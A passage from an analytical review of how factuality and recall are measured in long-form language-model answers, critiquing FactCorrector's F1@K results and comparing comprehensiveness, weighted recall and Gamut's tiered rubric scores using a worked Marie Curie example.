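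| Rewriting from search results | 0.278 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.083 |
| Rewriting from memory | 0.273 | 0.108 | 0.208 | 0.090 |
| RAC | 0.228 | 0.085 | 0.175 | 0.078 |
| CRITIC | 0.145 | 0.048 | 0.105 | 0.035 |

K is the median number of claims, and comprehensiveness is the share of relevant facts in a set of source texts that the answer states.

FactCorrector leads on precision and F1@K, but its lead over the two prompts shrinks from about 0.04 on precision to about 0.02 on F1@K, which also counts recall. Rewriting from search results has slightly higher recall than FactCorrector, and rewriting from memory ties with it on comprehensiveness. These gaps are too small to establish a new ranking, but they suggest that FactCorrector's advantage comes from making fewer errors rather than from giving the reader more information.

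Even the precision lead is less secure than the team claims. They describe the p-values as near zero and the advantage as consistent, but only 25 of the 48 published comparisons have p-values below 0.05. Against RAC and rewriting from search results, the two strongest rivals on biographies, only 7 of 24 do.

The comparison also favours FactCorrector because the same scorer, FactReasoner, guides the corrections and grades the result, using the same language model both times. The competing methods could not adjust their text in response to FactReasoner's assessments. *Ewe* had the same problem with VeriScore.

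### Corrections that grow longer

The scorer found these claim counts before and after FactCorrector. The last column estimates supported claims as P × N, using rounded averages.

| Test and scoring model | Precision | Claims | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veli5, Mixtral 8x22B | 70% → 93% | 8 → 15 | 5.6 → 14.0 |
| Veli5, Llama 3.3 70B | 78% → 97% | 11 → 19 | 8.6 → 18.4 |
| Veli5, Granite 4.0 Small | 74% → 93% | 8 → 10 | 5.9 → 9.3 |
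| Veli5, gpt-oss-120b | 62% → 84% | 8 → 15 | 5.0 → 12.6 |
| AskHistorians, Mixtral 8x22B | 84% → 87% | 17 → 18 | 14.3 → 15.7 |
| AskHistorians, Llama 3.3 70B | 89% → 92% | 21 → 20 | 18.7 → 18.4 |
| AskHistorians, Granite 4.0 Small | 89% → 90% | 17 → 15 | 15.1 → 13.5 |
| AskHistorians, gpt-oss-120b | 69% → 67% | 18 → 22 | 12.4 → 14.7 |

(An appendix table gives 82% instead of 84% for gpt-oss-120b on Veli5.)

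On Veli5 the number of supported claims grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, which deletion alone can't do. Recall up to K rose much less because it doesn't count supported claims beyond K. On ChatGPT's biographies the estimated number of supported claims also rose under every scoring model, from between 9 and 13 to between 15 and 21.

The gains nearly vanish on AskHistorians, a set of 200 history questions with answers by Llama 3.3 70B. The team attributes this to the quality of the original answers, whose precision was typically above 89%, leaving little room for improvement. But the published averages for the same texts are 89% with two scoring models, 84% with Mixtral and 69% with gpt-oss-120b. With gpt-oss-120b there was plenty of room for improvement, yet precision fell by two points.

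In the Granite row, precision rises by one point, but the answers contain about 1.5 fewer supported claims. This drop is near the limit of what the shortcut can detect, but it is in the wrong direction for a method meant to correct.

Most of the rivals did worse on AskHistorians and lowered precision, except RAC with Llama and gpt-oss-120b. With gpt-oss-120b, rewriting from memory raised the number of claims from 18 to 42 and cut precision from 69% to 42%. Supported claims therefore rose from about 12 to about 18, while unsupported claims rose from about 6 to about 24.

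### Which claims the corrections lost

A rising count can hide losses if the rewriter adds more true claims than it drops. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had people examine 30 corrected Veli5 answers claim by claim:

| Claims in the original answer | Average number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 2.3 | 67.4% corrected, 26.4% not properly corrected |
| Correct | 4.4 | 60.9% preserved, 9.2% partly preserved, 27.7% lost |

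FactCorrector thus fixed about 1.6 false claims per answer and dropped about 1.2 true ones. The rest of the gain came from new material. The published description doesn't specify whether reviewers counted removing a false claim as a correction, so some of the 67.4% may be deletions.

A second test used 100 true claims, each with one passage that supported it and one that contradicted it, so the right response was to change nothing. According to a separate judge model, FactCorrector preserved the meaning of 87% of the claims with Mixtral, 78% with Granite, 66% with gpt-oss-120b and 60% with Llama. The planted contradictions make this a harsh test, but real search results also conflict.

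The team published 17,522 answers with FactCorrector's rewrites as a dataset for training other correctors, so a model trained on it could also learn to drop correct claims.

### What F1@K leaves out

Two corrections in the paper show that F1@K depends only loosely on whether a correction answers the question. One user asked what a rainbow would look like if sunlight were polarised (its waves all vibrating in one direction). The corrected answer is that a rainbow would still form but its appearance "might change". Most of the rest describes the polarisation of ordinary rainbows, and it states several times that polarisation doesn't prevent a rainbow. This correction's F1@K is 0.97. The corrected answer about Nakamoto explains that he used a pseudonym, communicated by email and online forums, and gave no interviews, which is what the user wanted to know. Its F1@K is 0.32, perhaps because it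 is hard to confirm by search that someone never gave an interview.

F1@K also does not measure how important the deleted claims are. Suppose a biography of Marie Curie has 20 claims, 16 of them supported, and K is 20. Two filters each delete three false claims and two true ones, so they get the same score. The true claims that filter A deletes are that she won the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, while filter B deletes that she took a cycling honeymoon and that she was the youngest of five children.

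| | Draft | Filter A (loses both Nobel Prizes) | Filter B (loses the honeymoon and siblings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, N | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Supported claims, S | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Precision, P | 80% | 93% | 93% |
| F1@20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

F1@20 is the same for all three versions because the gain from removing three errors exactly offsets the loss of two true claims. The table does not show that filter A's biography leaves out why Curie is famous.

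### Scoring against a list of facts

Reference-based recall starts from the question instead of the answer. An evaluator collects reliable texts on the subject, extracts the facts that bear on the question, merges duplicates, and tests whether the answer contains each one. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, define the score as

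comprehensiveness = covered facts / (covered facts + missing facts)

Three members of that team also worked on FactCorrector, which uses this formula. Unlike F1@K, the method lists what is missing, so an evaluator can see that filter A lost the Nobel Prizes.

They tested three ways of sorting facts into covered and missing. The most elaborate splits both the answer and the source texts into claims, rates each source claim's relevance and compares claims in pairs to see which follow from others. It merges claims that imply each other. A source claim counts as covered if it follows from a claim in the answer, directly or through other claims. The method needs 2 × R × C + C × (C − 1) comparisons for R claims in the answer and C in the sources, which is 4,450 comparisons for an answer with 20 claims and sources with 50.

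A method that takes less compute generates questions from the texts, answers each one once from the answer being scored and once from the sources, and compares the replies. The method that takes the least compute gives one model the original question, the sources and the answer in a single prompt and asks it to list the facts the answer covers and the facts it leaves out.

On 50 examples checked by hand, the single prompt gave fully correct lists for 88%, the question method for 66% and the pairwise method for 48%. But the single prompt varied more in accuracy across models and sometimes failed to match differently worded facts when the source texts were long.

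Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, found a much larger problem with the single prompt when the lists are long. They tested it on questions with many answers, such as which film directors influenced European cinema. The model often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to something in the generated answer, so missing facts counted as covered. On one set of such questions, only 36% of the matches it reported were right. Their own method first selects a few likely candidates for each reference fact and then asks a model whether those candidates imply it. With the same model, 78% of the reported matches were right.

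Even the better method performed poorly on ordinary prose. On paragraphs about specialist subjects, the version with the highest precision found only 44% of the true matches. An evaluator who used it would mark as missing many facts that the answer contains.

People and models agree fairly well on whether two facts match. Three models and the researchers themselves judged 80 pairs of facts from each of two datasets. Fleiss' kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) between the models' majority vote and the researchers' was 0.87 on one dataset and 0.85 on the other. Most disagreements involved partial matches that people accepted and models rejected. For instance, one answer correctly described where the town of Pittston lies but omitted Luzerne County, which the reference fact mentioned.

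Abstraction earns credit only if the judge accepts partial matches. If the reference fact is that Curie was born in 1867, a strict judge marks it as missing from an answer that says "born in the 1860s", because the decade does not imply the year. Strict reference-based recall can therefore distinguish a correction from an abstraction, which S and F1@K cannot, but it scores abstraction and deletion the same.

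### Weighting the facts

A plain list would still not distinguish the two Curie filters. If the reference list has ten facts and the draft contains them all, each filter removes two and scores 80%.

*Beyond Precision* addresses this by having a language model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for salience, which is how central the fact is to the subject. The importance of a fact is

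importance = α × (relevance − 1) / 4 + β × (salience − 1) / 4

and weighted recall is the total importance of the covered facts divided by the total importance of all the facts. The main setting is α = β = 1, so importance runs from 0 to 2.

Suppose the ten facts about Curie have these ratings:

| Fact | Relevance, salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize in Physics | 5, 5 | 2 |
| Nobel Prize in Chemistry | 5, 5 | 2 |
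| Discovery of polonium and radium | 5, 5 | 2 |
| Year of birth | 4, 4 | 1.5 |
| Birthplace | 4, 4 | 1.5 |
| Year of death | 4, 4 | 1.5 |
| Marriage to Pierre Curie | 4, 3 | 1.25 |
| Father taught physics | 2, 2 | 0.5 |
| Youngest of five children | 2, 2 | 0.5 |
| Cycling honeymoon | 2, 1 | 0.25 |

The total is 13. Filter A keeps 9 of it, or 69%, and filter B keeps 12.25, or 94%.

The study scored six models and found that they cover a few very important facts better than the full list. It concludes that models are much better at precision than at recall, but on the LongFact questions, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

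The study's biography scores are low enough to raise doubts about its reference lists. GPT-4o mini wrote about 28 claims per biography but covered only 9.1% of the reference facts. Llama 3.1 8B's precision was 8.0%, whereas Amatya and colleagues measured 35.1% with VeriScore for the original version of that model. The instructions for building the lists may partly explain the low scores. They tell the model to choose facts that offer new insights or "something unusual about the topic", and an ordinary biography could omit many of those. The study doesn't compare its lists or its coverage verdicts with human judgement.

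### Gamut and the cost of leaving things out

A flat list also fails when many different answers would be equally good. If someone asks which dishes use a certain spice, a good answer names several, but no single dish is essential. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called Gamut that allows for this. Its 1,813 questions are about photographs, mostly taken with smart glasses, and each question has about 15 checks. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the checks using web search, and trained annotators corrected them.

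Each check belongs to one of three tiers: answer-critical, valuable or context. If a question has seven dishes as acceptable answers, the list might have an answer-critical check for naming at least two of them and a valuable check for each dish. For a process, the list has a check for every step and another for their order. The annotators needed at least one such structure in 98% of the questions.

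A judge decides whether an answer meets a check, partially meets it, misses it or contradicts it. The score for a tier is

s = (M + 0.5 × P − 2 × C) / (M + P + S + 2 × C)

where M, P, S and C here are the numbers of checks met, partially met, missing and contradicted. The final score gives the answer-critical tier a weight of 0.6, the valuable tier 0.3 and the context tier 0.1. If the three scientific facts about Curie are answer-critical and the last three in the table are context, filter A scores 60% and filter B 93%.

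The formula also distinguishes between the treatments of a false claim. Take a tier with ten checks, of which the answer meets eight, misses one and contradicts one:

| Treatment of the false claim | Tier score |
|---|---|
| Keep | 0.55 |
| Delete | 0.80 |
| Make vaguer | 0.85 |
| Correct | 0.90 |

This ranking serves most readers better than precision does. Deleting an error earns credit, making it vaguer earns a little more if the judge accepts the vaguer claim as a partial match, and correcting it earns the most. But the penalty applies only when an error contradicts something on the list. An answer could make twenty false claims about other matters without penalty, so an evaluator still has to report precision.

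Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues tested 14 models, and omission was the most common failure. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. Its answers missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. The weakest models missed about two-thirds of the checks. Some omissions occurred because the models failed to recognise the object in the photograph. When the team rewrote the questions to name the object, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7%.

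Two versions of Claude Opus show the trade-off between caution and content. The newer one, Opus 4.8, contradicted fewer of the checks than Opus 4.6 (2.6% against 5.2%) but missed more (38.6% against 32.6%). With the heavier penalty for contradictions, Opus 4.8 scores higher, 53.1% to 50.5%. On the questions that name the object, Opus 4.6 leads, 62.1% to 59.9%. The ranking therefore depends on both the version of the test and the penalty for an error.

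The 14 models ranked in the same order whether Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, and the two judges' scores were within 1.8 points of each other. This shows agreement between models, not with people. Gemini models took the top two places, and the agreement doesn't rule out that they benefited from Gemini having drafted the lists, since a model's list is likely to include the facts that model would think of.

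### Whether recall changes the ranking of interventions

FactCorrector also tests a small model, trained on the Veli5 corrections, that rewrites an answer in a single pass without searching. The study's clearest reversal is between this model and the full pipeline. The small model gained less precision than the pipeline with all four scoring models, but more recall up to K with three of them. With Llama, for example, the pipeline gained 0.27 in precision and 0.07 in recall, while the small model gained 0.25 and 0.11. The recall differences are 0.01 to 0.04, which is within the noise of a 200-question test.

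The results for biographies are similar. Averaged over the four models, FactCorrector and RAC have nearly the same precision gain (0.39 and 0.385), while RAC has the larger gain in comprehensiveness (about 0.15, compared with 0.14 for FactCorrector). The order changes, but the difference is again too small for the data to resolve.

Recall varies more between models than between correctors. On LongFact in *Beyond Precision*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest precision (28.6%) and the highest recall (44.4%) of the six models. It made about eight claims for every fact on the reference list, compared with four or five for the others.

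No published study appears to have ranked decoding-time methods by reference-based recall. The nearest substitute is a FActScore table that includes response rates and claim counts. *DHI* (2026) presents a method that trains a copy of the model to hallucinate and steers the original away from what the copy would write. Multiplying precision, claims per answer and the share of prompts answered gives the supported claims per prompt:

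| Method | Precision | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | Supported claims per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat model, greedy | 63.8% | 37.5% | 45.7 | 10.9 |
| with ITI | 62.4% | 41.9% | 40.8 | 10.7 |
| with DoLa | 61.3% | 40.7% | 48.7 | 12.2 |
| with ICD, an earlier method like DHI | 66.3% | 36.1% | 46.6 | 11.2 |
| with DHI | 68.1% | 41.2% | 49.9 | 14.0 |
| 70B chat model, greedy | 64.4% | 50.5% | 42.8 | 13.9 |
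| with contrastive decoding | 60.3% | 62.2% | 48.7 | 18.3 |

DHI is best among the 7B methods on both measures. DoLa is last on precision and second on supported claims, although it leads ICD and greedy decoding by only about one claim. The two measures differ more for the 70B model. Contrastive decoding, which favours words that the 70B model rates more highly than the 7B model does, lowers precision by four points but adds more than four supported claims per prompt, mostly because the model declines fewer questions. It also adds about four unsupported claims. Ranking methods by precision alone would put it below greedy decoding, but a reader who wanted an answer might prefer it.

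These counts include every supported claim, important or not. Scoring the saved biographies against a reference list of important facts would show whether DoLa's or DHI's extra claims include those facts.

### The case against recall scores

A reference list drawn from a few retrieved documents can only include what those documents mention, so a corrected answer gets no credit for an important true fact that they leave out. If the documents contain misinformation, an answer loses credit for omitting it, as Dejl and colleagues acknowledge. The score also depends on how finely the evaluator splits the sources. On 500 questions from the same Reddit forum as Veli5, gpt-oss-120b covered 71% of the relevant facts by the question method and 83% by the single prompt. The model had the source texts and instructions to be comprehensive, so it did leave things out, but the share is uncertain.

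This matters less when comparing an answer before and after an intervention. Both versions are scored against the same list, so a gap in it affects both scores, and a fall from 90% to 70% means that the intervention removed facts the draft contained. The list must come from outside the two answers, because if the evaluator built it from the draft, no correction could raise the score. Goren and colleagues' information-based coverage has this limitation, since it compares the new answer with the draft's own detail.

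A more basic objection is that many users don't want a complete answer. Someone who asks when Curie was born needs one date, and a metric shouldn't mark the answer down for omitting polonium. A model can also raise its recall by writing everything it knows, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite nearly did, which leaves the reader to find the useful facts among eight times as many claims.

Gamut's tiers partly answer this objection, because answer-critical facts alone earn 60% of the score and context adds at most 10%. A shorter list of facts would answer it more fully. *Beyond Precision* also measures recall on only the most important fact and on the top five, and an evaluator could choose the cut-off to suit the question. Nobody can say exactly where the cut-off belongs for a request like "tell me about Marie Curie", but a biography that omits both Nobel Prizes fails at any cut-off. Precision and F1@K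 do not detect that omission.
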